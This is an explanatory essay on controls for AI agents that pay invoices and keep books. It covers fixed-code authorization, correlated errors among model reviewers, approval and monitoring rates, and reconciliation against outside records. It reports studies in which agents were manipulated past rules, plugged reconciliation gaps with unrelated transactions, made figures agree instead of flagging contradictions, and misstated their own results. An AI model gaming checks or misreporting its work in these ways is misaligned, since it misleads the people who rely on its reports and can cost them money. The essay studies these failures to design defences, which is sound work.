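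### Letting the model propose and fixed code authorize

The company can avoid much of this testing by not using the agent's judgement as the control. In the design Song recommends, the model proposes an action, and ordinary software outside the model authorizes or rejects it, then carries it out if authorized.

The payment agent would read the invoice, which may be a scan or an email in any layout, and fill in a form with the supplier, the order number, the quantities and the prices. The ERP software would then run the three-way match against its own records, take the bank account from its list of approved suppliers, compare the amount with the $10,000 limit, and pay or block. An auditor could test the ERP software's part of the process once and benchmark it.

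The agent would still make mistakes, but most of them would do less harm. If it read 40 chairs as 400, the match would block the invoice. If it picked the wrong order from the same supplier, and that order had the same price and quantity, the match would pass, but the money would still go to an approved supplier for an amount the company had ordered and received. This protection depends on the agent having no access to the records the code checks, because an agent that can enter goods receipts can make any invoice match.

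Emett and colleagues apply their confidence threshold and review queue to an agent that reconciles accounts. The agent may post an entry to the ledger automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds the threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Several people have to approve any change to the threshold. Someone also checks a sample of entries for accuracy afterwards and keeps monitoring the model's behaviour.

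The threshold in this example is fixed, but the AI system produces the confidence score that the code compares with it. In the three-way match, by contrast, the code compares an invoice with records that other people made. A threshold of 95 percent is useful only as long as entries with that score are right about 95 percent of the time, and a new version of the model could change this even if nobody changes the threshold. The sampling and monitoring are therefore essential, and it would be a mistake to benchmark an auto-posting control as if it were an ordinary match.

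How much evidence the company needs depends on how it uses the agent's output. Under Emett and colleagues' working definition, management relies on AI when it depends on the system's outputs as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or working. Management is relying on AI, for example, if the system matches journal entries to supporting documents and a manager approves the posting after seeing only the AI's output. The company then has to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence for an audit. It may need proportionately less evidence in a case of non-reliance, where the AI system only suggests matches and the person responsible repeats the matching on all or a sample of the items and documents the review.

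Non-reliance seems too generous a label when a person repeats only a sample of the agent's work. If someone repeats the match on 100 of the agent's 10,000 invoices, the other 9,900 payments still depend on the agent being right. Fixed code that repeats the match on every invoice would come closer to non-reliance, although in Emett and colleagues' example a person does it. Even with such code, the company would rely on the agent to copy the figures from the invoice correctly.

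### What the 2026 papers tested

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes the most detailed version of the design. The agent submits a proposal in fixed fields. Separate software checks it against the current policy, the limits and any required approvals, and issues a single-use authorization that expires and covers only that exact amount, recipient and payment route. The payment software checks the authorization again before moving the money.

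One study compared three designs on 48 scripted cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations, 36 of which were attempts to get an unauthorized action through. In the first design, the agent had direct access to execution and carried out all 36. The second ran common checks in the software around the agent before each action and let 20 through. The third, full design let none through. All three designs accepted the eight legitimate cases.

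The second design's checks stopped excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. Its 20 failures involved outdated policies, injected instructions, authorizations used twice, and recipients or payment routes switched after the check. Such a switch could easily happen with invoices. If the match approves $2,000 for one supplier, and a later step reads the account number from a file that the agent can edit, the money can go to an account that nobody checked.

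Gong and colleagues note that their test involved no live language model, so it does not estimate how often an agent would try any of these things. They expected every result to be either zero or all, because each design either contained a mandatory check or lacked it. They did not test stolen keys, collusion, or an attack on the authorizing software, and they do not claim that the design works in production.

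Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, did use live models. An AI seller negotiated with 50 simulated buyers who tried to manipulate it, for example by inventing a personal crisis or telling it to ignore its instructions. The seller was not to go below $90. A control layer checked each proposed action before it took effect and could approve, revise, block or escalate it. In the main comparison, the share of negotiations in which the seller did something forbidden fell from 88 percent to zero, and the share that ended in a valid deal rose from 12 to 96 percent. A separate run compared six versions:

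| Version | Negotiations with a violation | Negotiations with a valid deal |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 94% | 6% |
| Rules in the prompt only | 98% | 2% |
| Check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| Monitor that can only allow or block | 0% | 62% |
| Control layer without repair | 0% | 60% |
| Control layer with repair | 0% | 94% |

Reminding the model of the rules did not help at all here, while mandatory checks in code eliminated the violations. That is not very surprising, since the checks block the kinds of action that count as violations. It is more informative that about four in ten negotiations ended without a valid deal when the checks could only block. Most of these reached one when the code could also repair a proposal, for instance by raising an offer of $85 to $90.

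Software usually cannot repair an invoice payment this way. If it cut a $12,000 invoice to $10,000 to fit the agent's limit, the company would still owe $2,000. The payment has to wait for a person instead, so a company that uses this design for invoices should expect a queue. The experiment cannot be used to predict the queue's length, because most suppliers are not trying to manipulate the agent.

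Shi and colleagues list further limits. A language model wrote the buyers' profiles, the test covered one kind of price negotiation, and the layer controlled only the seller. Indirect wording might get past the layer's checks, and the researchers did not test a buyer who works out the minimum price and keeps offering it.

Song offers the least evidence about agents. One of its two case studies uses constructed numbers, and the other is working code with no language model in it. Song calls a controlled study with a named model the most important next step. The working code does show how fixed software can be wrong. It had to divide a demand of 600 kilowatts between two data centres, one with 400 available and one whose record was missing. A common programming shortcut treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts that might not exist. Payment software can make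 the same error if its search for earlier invoices fails and the code treats this as finding none, so the company can pay a duplicate invoice.

Fixed code also depends on someone keeping its rules up to date. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent does the three-way match itself on a $45,000 invoice. It declares the match satisfied because the purchase order is for the same amount and is marked "approved", although the same record shows that procurement's approval is still pending. The supplier's record also carries a flag that calls for a procurement review, but the agent's written procedure treats anything under $50,000 as standard and doesn't include checking that flag. The procedure is out of date, because company policy has required a procurement review above $25,000 since October 2024. Code that enforced the current policy would have blocked the payment, but code with the old $50,000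 threshold would have released it and every similar invoice until someone corrected the setting.

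## Does a second approver or reviewer still protect when agents do the work?

When the software's checks let a wrong payment through, a second person may still catch it. Companies arrange this through segregation of duties, which divides a transaction into four tasks and gives them to different people. For a payment, initiation is entering the invoice, approval is deciding to pay it, recording is posting it to the ledger, and custody is control over the bank account. A clerk who enters a false invoice needs someone else to approve it. If an employee with access to the bank account steals money, they can't hide the gap between the ledger and the bank balance, because they can't change the ledger.

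An error or fraud should therefore get through only if two people make independent mistakes or conspire, and a dishonest employee who looks for an accomplice risks being reported.

### One agent with four duties

The payment agent already does the work of the clerk and the approver. If it also posts payments to the ledger and its login can release money from the bank, it has all four duties. If it then confuses two suppliers with similar names, it will enter, approve, pay and record the invoice under the same wrong name, and the company's own records will all agree.

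Splitting four steps among four agents doesn't help an auditor if the agents share a service account, because the log still shows one identity carrying out all four. Separate logins put four names in the log, but if the same model runs behind all of them, the agents share the same weaknesses. In an identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues deployed, one agent passed work to others whose results influenced the decision, and the audit trail left it unclear which agent had decided. To reconstruct decisions, Guda and colleagues had to treat the messages between agents as the main audit evidence, ahead of the records of each model's calls.

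Even properly separated agents may not review each other. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with agents in four business systems. When one agent closed a sale, others recorded the revenue, bought the outside services needed to deliver it, and raised the salesperson's commission. No agent had conflicting access, so every access review passed. After nine months, internal auditors found 87 sales on which the commission was larger than the profit margin. Each agent had done its own step, but nobody had checked whether the sale as a whole was profitable. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which sells advice on such problems, and they don't name the company, so the case illustrates the problem better than it shows how often it happens. Their advice to check duties across the whole transaction still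 makes sense, because a conflict between systems can't be seen by looking at any one of them.

Emett and colleagues add that whoever can configure an AI system should not also approve or review its outputs. They also warn that an agent that routes work can itself create conflicts of duties. For example, if the payment agent chooses who reviews its exceptions, it could send them all to the reviewer who answers fastest.

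### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer misses 10 percent of wrong invoices, and a second reviewer is equally good. If their misses are independent, both miss 10 percent of 10 percent, which is 1 percent. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each reviewer and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's misses tell you nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same invoices. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. Put differently, once the first reviewer has missed an invoice, the second has a 55 percent chance of missing it too.

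If 200 of the agent's 10,000 monthly invoices are wrong and average $2,000, one reviewer lets through 20 of them, worth $40,000. Two independent reviewers let through two, worth $4,000. If the reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, they let through 11, worth $22,000. The second reviewer is still useful, but a company that assumed independence would expect less than a fifth of the actual loss.

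### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models make many of the same mistakes. The largest test of this is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after accounting for these similarities. A company that replaces both its agent and its reviewer with better models may therefore get fewer errors in total, but with a larger share common to both models.

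Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the kind of correlation used in the formula. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

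Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. For this panel, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Human panels were worth roughly twice as many independent votes, although that estimate treats all the human judges as interchangeable.

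People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable. But the correlation was 0.44 on a separate task with definite right answers, so debatable errors don't fully explain the result. A bigger problem is that the models were wrong about a third of the time, which is too often for checking invoices. If a correlation of 0.39 still held for two reviewers who each miss 10 percent of errors, about 4.5 percent would get past both.

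The pattern appears in other subjects too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The 0.77 figure is based on the size of forecasting errors, so it can't be used in the formula for missed invoices.

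None of these experiments used invoices, and two copies of one model should be more alike than most of the pairs they tested.

### Lenient reviews of similar models

A reviewer that shares the agent's mistakes will tend to approve them. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each provider mark the other models' answers, using its own answers as the key. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from their own provider. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were different.

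This result can occur without favouritism, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Similarly, if the agent reads a smudged 3 as an 8, a reviewer using the same model may also read an 8 and report that the amount is right. A stronger reviewer would make fewer such mistakes, but it would still overlook the ones it shares with the agent. The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of model reviewers, since the judges compared answers without checking them against any evidence. A reviewer that has to find the amount on the purchase order might notice the error.

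### What would make a second model independent?

Emett and colleagues list comparing results across independent AI models, or with a deterministic algorithm, as one way to check AI outputs. This helps when the models disagree, because the company can then hold the payment and ask a person. Agreement is weaker evidence. On the sentence pairs where all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. A company should therefore be cautious about approving a payment because the models agree.

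**Different models.** Buying the second model from another company is a start, but each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different companies. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to choose models by comparing 38 models' answers to open-ended questions. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which shows how many patterns of text they share, and adjusted for the characters each model used. On ten other tests, the most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers were almost unrelated to correlated failure. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, and Tieman and Markou haven't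 yet tested whether choosing such pairs makes a group of models more reliable. They suggest comparing whole agents, including their instructions, memory and tools, because the model is only part of what determines a failure.

The second agent should work from different information than the first. If it reads the first agent's description of an invoice, it inherits any error in that description, so it should get the purchase order and the goods receipt directly from the company's records. Those records can also mislead both agents. Guda and colleagues found that an outdated policy in the document store their agents searched had led the agents to demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. A second agent searching the same store would probably have agreed with the first. Hidden instructions in an invoice may also work on every agent that reads it, which would give an attacker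 the same result as collusion without recruiting anyone.

A reviewer with different information also needs enough authority to affect the decision. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven model judges with a separate verification signal made the panel more accurate, but only when the vote was close. Otherwise, the remaining judges outvoted it. A company can avoid this by letting any one reviewer stop a payment, though this causes more false alarms.

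**The reviewer needs a different job from the agent it checks.** Two agents with the same instructions will share any gap in them. Rewording the instructions is unlikely to be enough, because the correlation between Kohli's judges hardly changed when they got a reworded question, and it rose to 0.46 when they had to reason step by step. The payment agent might match an invoice to its order, for instance, while the reviewer looks for evidence that the company has already paid for the same delivery.

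The two agents should have different owners, because an administrator who can change both can weaken both. Someone outside the payments team should control the reviewer's settings and approve its updates. The two owners should also update their models on different days, so that a fault in a new version doesn't affect both agents at once.

Meeting all four conditions may cost more than the second opinion is worth on a $2,000 invoice. When a check only requires comparing numbers, it is cheaper to have fixed code authorize the payment.

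### People who approve nearly everything

A human approver satisfies most of these conditions, at least if they look at the invoice. The best published figures on whether people look come from programming agents, which ask users for permission before running a command that could do damage. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. People may reject a plan for reasons of taste, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of care, but users evidently read some of what the agent sends them.

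A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a programming task. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a model assesses each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

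Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through. Adding them as second reviewers would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0 to 10.4 percent. Their misses were close to statistically independent of the automatic check's, so the gain was small mainly because they caught only one error in seven overall.

These numbers call for some caution because Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it while making the automatic check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, although they knew they were being evaluated. An accountant who will have to explain a missing $50,000 might read more carefully, but several approvers let through a mistaken payment by Citibank to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon.

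Outside the experiment, many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. When an approval step interrupts people too often, they can therefore stop paying attention to it or bypass it, in which case it no longer blocks anything.

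### Asking less often

One remedy is to reduce the number of requests. A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can work freely but can't reach outside files or networks without permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84 percent in internal testing. OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its own programming agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. People would have had to answer the other 720 requests, but a separate reviewing agent examined them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. After the denials, the programming agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

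The reviewing agent approved 99 percent of what it saw, an even higher rate than Claude Code's users. To judge whether the agent was careful, a company would also need to know how many of the 713 actions were dangerous.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives such a figure for an earlier version of its automatic check. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders those flags. Together they blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A payment reviewer could make the same mistake if a manager wrote "please settle things with this supplier" and the agent paid an invoice the company was disputing. Anthropic does not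 recommend the check as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

The check is a Claude model reviewing another Claude model, so a reviewer from the same family can evidently catch a good deal. The reviewer has a different job from the agent and, as explained below, different information.

The payment agent's equivalent of a sandbox would let it read invoices and prepare payments without approval. Small payments that pass the match could go through under the daily limit, and a person would review only the rest. If 500 invoices a month need review, that is about 25 each working day. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation similarly advises that if too many of a programming agent's routine actions need review, the company should adjust the boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve them. Anthropic also puts most of its engineering effort into access boundaries, because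 any probabilistic check will miss something, but it reports that many of its most surprising security failures occurred at those boundaries.

### Checking the invoice or reading the summary

Fewer requests give an approver more time, but the approver also has to spend it on the right documents. Suppose a maintenance firm bills $12,000 for 120 hours at $100 an hour. The invoice is above the agent's limit, so a manager has to approve it. The agent writes in its summary that the hours match the signed time sheet, but it has misread the time sheet, which shows 102 hours.

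A manager who reads only the agent's summary will find nothing wrong, because 120 hours at $100 is $12,000. This review adds almost no protection against an error in the summary, because the manager relies on the same wrong figure. If the manager instead re-performs the check using the time sheet, they will find 102 hours and refuse to pay the extra $1,800. An auditor can't tell from the approval log which kind of review took place, because both leave a name and a date.

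For this reason, Anthropic gives its automatic check the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the documents the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them can't reach the check directly. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the check became worse at spotting actions that went too far. An invoice reviewer has to read the documents, but can do so before reading the agent's conclusions.

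Re-performing all of the agent's work would cancel most of the savings from using it. At three minutes an invoice, checking 10,000 invoices would take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time employees. Checking only the 500 that need a person would take 25 hours. Emett and colleagues accept anything from full re-performance to a sample of exceptions, depending on the risk. Whichever invoices the company chooses, its approval screen could require the manager to enter the hours worked, such as 102, before it displays the agent's summary, so that the manager has to open the time sheet.

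## What can a reconciliation prove, and what must the records be compared with?

The time sheet could settle whether the job took 102 or 120 hours because the agent had not written it. Reconciliation applies the same idea to whole sets of records. An accountant compares two records of the same facts and explains every difference.

### A bank reconciliation with one unexplained difference

Suppose the payment agent's company has a ledger showing $1,240,000 in the bank on 31 March, while the bank's statement shows $1,232,500. A difference is normal, because the company and the bank often record the same payment on different days. The accountant ticks off every ledger entry that also appears on the statement, then examines what is left.

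Two of the leftover items are only timing differences. A customer's $15,000 check arrived on the afternoon of the 31st, and the company recorded it at once, but the bank did not credit it until 2 April. Accountants call this a deposit in transit. The agent also released a $9,500 payment late on the 31st, which was in the ledger but had not yet cleared at the bank.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance on the bank statement | $1,232,500 |
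| Add the deposit in transit | + $15,000 |
| Subtract the uncleared payment | − $9,500 |
| Bank balance adjusted for timing | $1,238,000 |
| Balance in the ledger | $1,240,000 |
| Unexplained difference | $2,000 |

The bank account holds $2,000 less than the ledger shows. The accountant finds two payments of $2,000 to the same supplier on the bank statement for 14 March, but only one in the ledger. The payment software had lost its connection, received no reply from the bank, and sent the instruction a second time. The company records the second payment and asks the supplier to return the money.

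A careless or dishonest accountant could have closed the gap by posting $2,000 to bank charges, an entry accountants call a plug. An invented $2,000 deposit in transit would also close it, but only for a while, because a real deposit reaches the bank within days. The reviewer should therefore check that last month's timing items appear on this month's statement.

The size of the difference is a poor guide to the size of the errors. If the ledger lacked a receipt of $50,000 and a payment of $52,000, the difference would also be $2,000. The accountant has to match individual items, because totals can agree even when the records contain errors that cancel out.

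### What agreement leaves out

With the $2,000 explained, the company has good evidence that its ledger includes every movement on the bank account, at the right amount. It still does not know whether it should have made the payments. Suppose an employee gets a fake supplier onto the approved list and the agent pays it $6,000. The payment appears in both the ledger and the statement, so the two agree. The duplicate chair invoice from the first example would also have passed the reconciliation, because the company had recorded both payments.

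An item missing from both records is just as hard to find. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on month-end accounting for invented companies, one of them a law firm. The firm sometimes pays costs for a client and recovers them later, and it should record these advances as an asset. The agent had to compare the firm's list of advances with the general ledger. Both showed $0.00 because the firm had booked $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense instead.

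Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, reported that the records reconciled and that the ledger needed no adjustment. It had retrieved the lawyers' bills but never opened the document that authorized the firm to recover them. Its arithmetic was correct, but it treated two matching zeros as evidence that nothing was missing. It met 11 of the 24 grading criteria.

### Records the actor cannot write to

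Agreement between two records is evidence only if they would disagree when something is wrong. An agent that can write to both records can make them match whether or not the money is there, so the company learns nothing from the match. The second record has to come from a source the agent cannot change.

Under the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained through someone else, and an original is better than a copy. The company's own records are more reliable when the controls over them work well. A balance the auditor gets directly from the bank therefore ranks above a bank statement the company hands over, even though the bank is the source of both.

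Russell Wasendorf, the founder of Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, exploited this difference for almost twenty years. He had the bank's statements delivered to him unopened and replaced them with forgeries made with ordinary office software, a scanner and a printer. The National Futures Association, the industry body that oversaw the firm, tried to confirm the balance with the bank, but its letters went to a post office box that Wasendorf had rented, and he wrote the replies himself.

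In 2012 the association began confirming balances with banks electronically. Shortly after authorizing the check on his own firm, Wasendorf attempted suicide and left a signed confession. Peregrine had reported more than $220 million of customers' money at the bank, but the account held about $5 million.

The association had chosen the right source, but the person it was checking controlled how the information reached it. An agent can end up in the same position without anyone planning it. If the payment agent downloads the bank statement and saves it as a spreadsheet, and a program then compares that spreadsheet with the ledger, the agent controls both sides of the comparison. Even if the agent forges nothing, one misread line in the conversion can hide a wrong payment. The comparison program should fetch the statement directly from the bank, using a read-only login that the agent doesn't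 have.

### What tax returns show about outside records

Tax authorities have the best figures on how much outside records matter, because they receive some kinds of income information from third parties and not others. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates, largely from random audits, how much of each kind of income people misreport. Its figures for 2014 to 2016 are:

| Kind of income | What others report to the tax authority | Share misreported |
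|---|---|---|
| Wages | The employer reports them and withholds tax | 1% |
| Interest, dividends, pensions | The payer reports most of the information | 6% |
| Capital gains, partnership income | Others report some of the information | 15% |
| Sole proprietors' profits, rents, farm income | Others report little or nothing | 55% |

Outside reporting may not cause the whole difference. Running a small business involves more complicated records than earning a salary, so honest mistakes are more likely. People who want to hide income may also prefer that kind of work.

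A Danish experiment, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) by Henrik Kleven and four colleagues, addresses some of these doubts. The researchers and the tax authority sampled just over 40,000 taxpayers. The authority carried out thorough, unannounced audits of a randomly chosen half and left the other half unaudited. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to some taxpayers, also chosen at random. The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no detectable effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little left to correct.

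Kleven and colleagues conclude that most Danes were unable to cheat successfully, rather than unwilling to cheat. The audits probably understate the contrast, since an auditor can easily miss a cash sale that nobody wrote down.

Some of this effect comes from taxpayers knowing that the authority will compare the figures, and an agent may not respond to that knowledge in the same way. But the comparison is useful even if it deters no one. If an employer reports a salary of $60,000 and the tax return shows $50,000, a computer can find the difference whatever the reason. A company that compares its agent's payments with the bank's records can at least find such differences.

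### When AI models keep the books

So far the agent has only paid invoices, but companies also want agents to do the bookkeeping and possibly the reconciliations. In an early test called AccountingBench, the AI company Penrose gave models a year of financial data from a real software company, asked them to close the books each month, and compared their figures with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's figures after the first month. As errors built up, balances drifted more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars, from the accountant's. These scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

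Penrose's finding that some models searched for unrelated transactions and used them to plug differences between balances is still relevant. For a control, this matters more than an ordinary mistake. If an agent records $2,000 as $200, the difference remains and the next reconciliation will show it. But if the agent fills the gap with an unrelated $1,800 transaction, the reconciliation balances and nobody looks further. A company should therefore ask separately how often an agent makes errors and how often it hides a difference to pass a check.

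The 2026 benchmarks mostly measure the first. Benchek and colleagues gave nine models 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and recording expenses, and ran each task eight times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 percent of the grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks completely right in all eight runs. For 58 percent of the tasks, every model failed in every run.

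Most of the failures look like incompetence. In 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models, reasoning errors were the main cause 59 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the model. The models usually found the right documents but applied them wrongly. For example, Claude Fable 5 accepted a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The models also had little opportunity to game the grading criteria, because they could not see them.

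These scores come from deliberately hard tasks, which the designers selected because three earlier models had scored low on them. Models have also improved quickly. On the *APEX Benchmarks* page of Mercor, the company behind the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon now has the top score, 71.5 percent. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes a version with 100 tasks and an average over four runs instead of three, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Mercor, which sells training data for AI models, still concludes that agents cannot reliably close the books.

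*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) started one step earlier, with invoices, bank statements and contracts. Six models had to turn each bundle of documents into journal entries and a balance sheet, and report any contradiction that made this impossible. The best model, GPT-5, produced a completely correct balance sheet for 46 percent of the ordinary bundles.

One of their experiments resembles the problem of the plug. A program recalculated the balance sheet from a model's own entries, showed the model how far off its reported figures were in each section, and gave it one chance to revise them. For three models, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the same feedback made them worse at recognizing contradictory documents. Across 23 bundles with a deliberate contradiction, the share identified correctly fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash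 (which could be chance), 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Tumpati and colleagues think that the feedback pushed the models towards making the numbers agree, when they should have reported that the documents disagreed. Nothing suggests that the models meant to deceive. But the result for a company would be much the same, because a balanced sheet would hide a contradiction that somebody needed to investigate. An agent that keeps the books should therefore be able to propose an explanation for a difference but not clear it. Clearing it should require a specific line on the bank statement or a person's decision.

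Agents may also neglect reconciliation when nobody requires it. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had eleven models run the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. Each month a model could close the books, try to raise money, or do nothing, and only closing the books gave it an accurate view of the company's position. Two experienced finance professionals closed the books in 94.3 percent of months. The models did so in about 12.5 percent of months on average, calculated from the results for each model. One large model kept requesting forecasts and never closed the books.

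Both professionals kept the company solvent to the end, while the models did so in fewer than a fifth of their runs. The model that closed the books most often also kept the company solvent most often, although with so few models this could be a coincidence. The simulation exaggerates how much bookkeeping gets in the way of other work, since a real company can close its books and talk to investors in the same month. A deployer can avoid the problem by having software start the reconciliation on a fixed date, whatever the agent is doing.

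Using another model as the checker can produce false alarms and miss real errors. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, took financial statements from 43 large US companies, inserted single errors into some copies, and asked models whether the figures were consistent. In nine of 14 complete runs, the models reported errors in at least 95 percent of the statements that had none. One run produced no false alarms and found every error when the figures were exact, but it found 79 percent when they were rounded, as published figures normally are.

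So many false alarms would wear reviewers out, just as too many approval requests do. Panda also tests only whether statements are internally consistent. A competent forger makes the columns add up, so Peregrine's statements might well have passed.

### When agents report on their own work

The summary an agent writes at the end of a job is only the agent's claim about the work, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that such claims can be wrong.

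When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published figures on how often its models' answers misrepresented their reasoning or actions, for example by claiming to have used a tool when they hadn't. In conversations typical of ChatGPT's traffic, OpenAI flagged 4.8 percent of answers from its earlier model o3 and 2.1 percent of those from GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. The figures are approximate because another AI model did the flagging, and ordinary conversations differ from paying invoices. If the 2.1 percent rate applied to the payment agent, the agent would misrepresent its reasoning or actions on about 210 of its 10,000 invoices each month.

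FinBalance (Tumpati and colleagues, 2026) compared the balance sheet a model reported with the one that followed from its own entries, which does not require judging what the model was thinking. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47.3 percent of ordinary cases, but the balance sheet it reported was correct in only 6.7 percent. In many cases, then, its bookkeeping was good enough but it misstated the result. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 points between the two rates, and GPT-5 had almost none.

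The models also cited evidence unreliably. When Gemini 3 Flash recorded the right amount in the right accounts, it cited the wrong supporting documents 52 percent of the time. Firmer instructions to cite correctly reduced this error rate by only 1.4 points. Removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points, which suggests that the model was confusing similar documents. A reviewer who sees a correct amount next to an invoice number would probably assume that someone had checked that invoice.

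Neither measurement shows how often an agent lies. A company that relies on the summaries has a problem in either case, and it can use the same remedy for both, which is to compare each claim with a record from somewhere else:

| What the agent reports | Record to compare it with | Who creates that record | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It paid a supplier $2,000 | Payment confirmation, fetched directly from the bank | The bank | The company may not have owed the money |
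| The goods arrived | Entry in the receiving system | Warehouse staff | Staff may have miscounted, or be part of a fraud |
| No invoice is overdue | Account statement, sent directly to the accounts team | The supplier | The supplier may be overcharging, or may not exist |
| It checked the purchase order before paying | Access log of the ERP software | The ERP software | The agent may have misread the order |

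The bank confirmation is the easiest to automate. A program can compare every payment with it each day, which shortens the detection lag from up to a month to about a day. Supplier statements take more work, so a company might ask its largest suppliers for one every month and choose a few others at random.

The invented supplier could still pass the first three comparisons. The bank would confirm the payment, an accomplice in the warehouse could enter a false receipt, and the fraudster could write the supplier's statement. To find the fraud, the company would need to check the supplier against a source that neither the fraudster nor the accomplice controls, such as the public register of companies, or visit the supplier's address.

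The deployer has to check who writes the entries in the access log as well as who can change them. Many agents produce their own record of each step. Storing that record where nobody can edit it prevents later tampering, but an entry may have been false when it was written, for example if the agent recorded opening a purchase order that it had not opened. The ERP software should write the entry when it displays the order, and send it directly to a system where the agent has no login.

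## Does the prospect of detection deter an agent that cannot be punished?

If a clerk did the payment agent's work, an access log that the clerk could not edit would discourage the clerk from cheating even before anyone read it. Companies count on this deterrence when they accept controls that find a wrong payment only after the money has gone.

Finding a wrong payment helps a company in four ways. The company can get the money back. It can remove whoever made the payment, by dismissing an employee or revoking a login. It can learn from the case, for example that the matching rule has a gap, and repair the rule. Finally, the expectation of being found out may deter people from making wrong payments. Only deterrence requires an actor who cares about consequences, so the other three still help when the agent doesn't.

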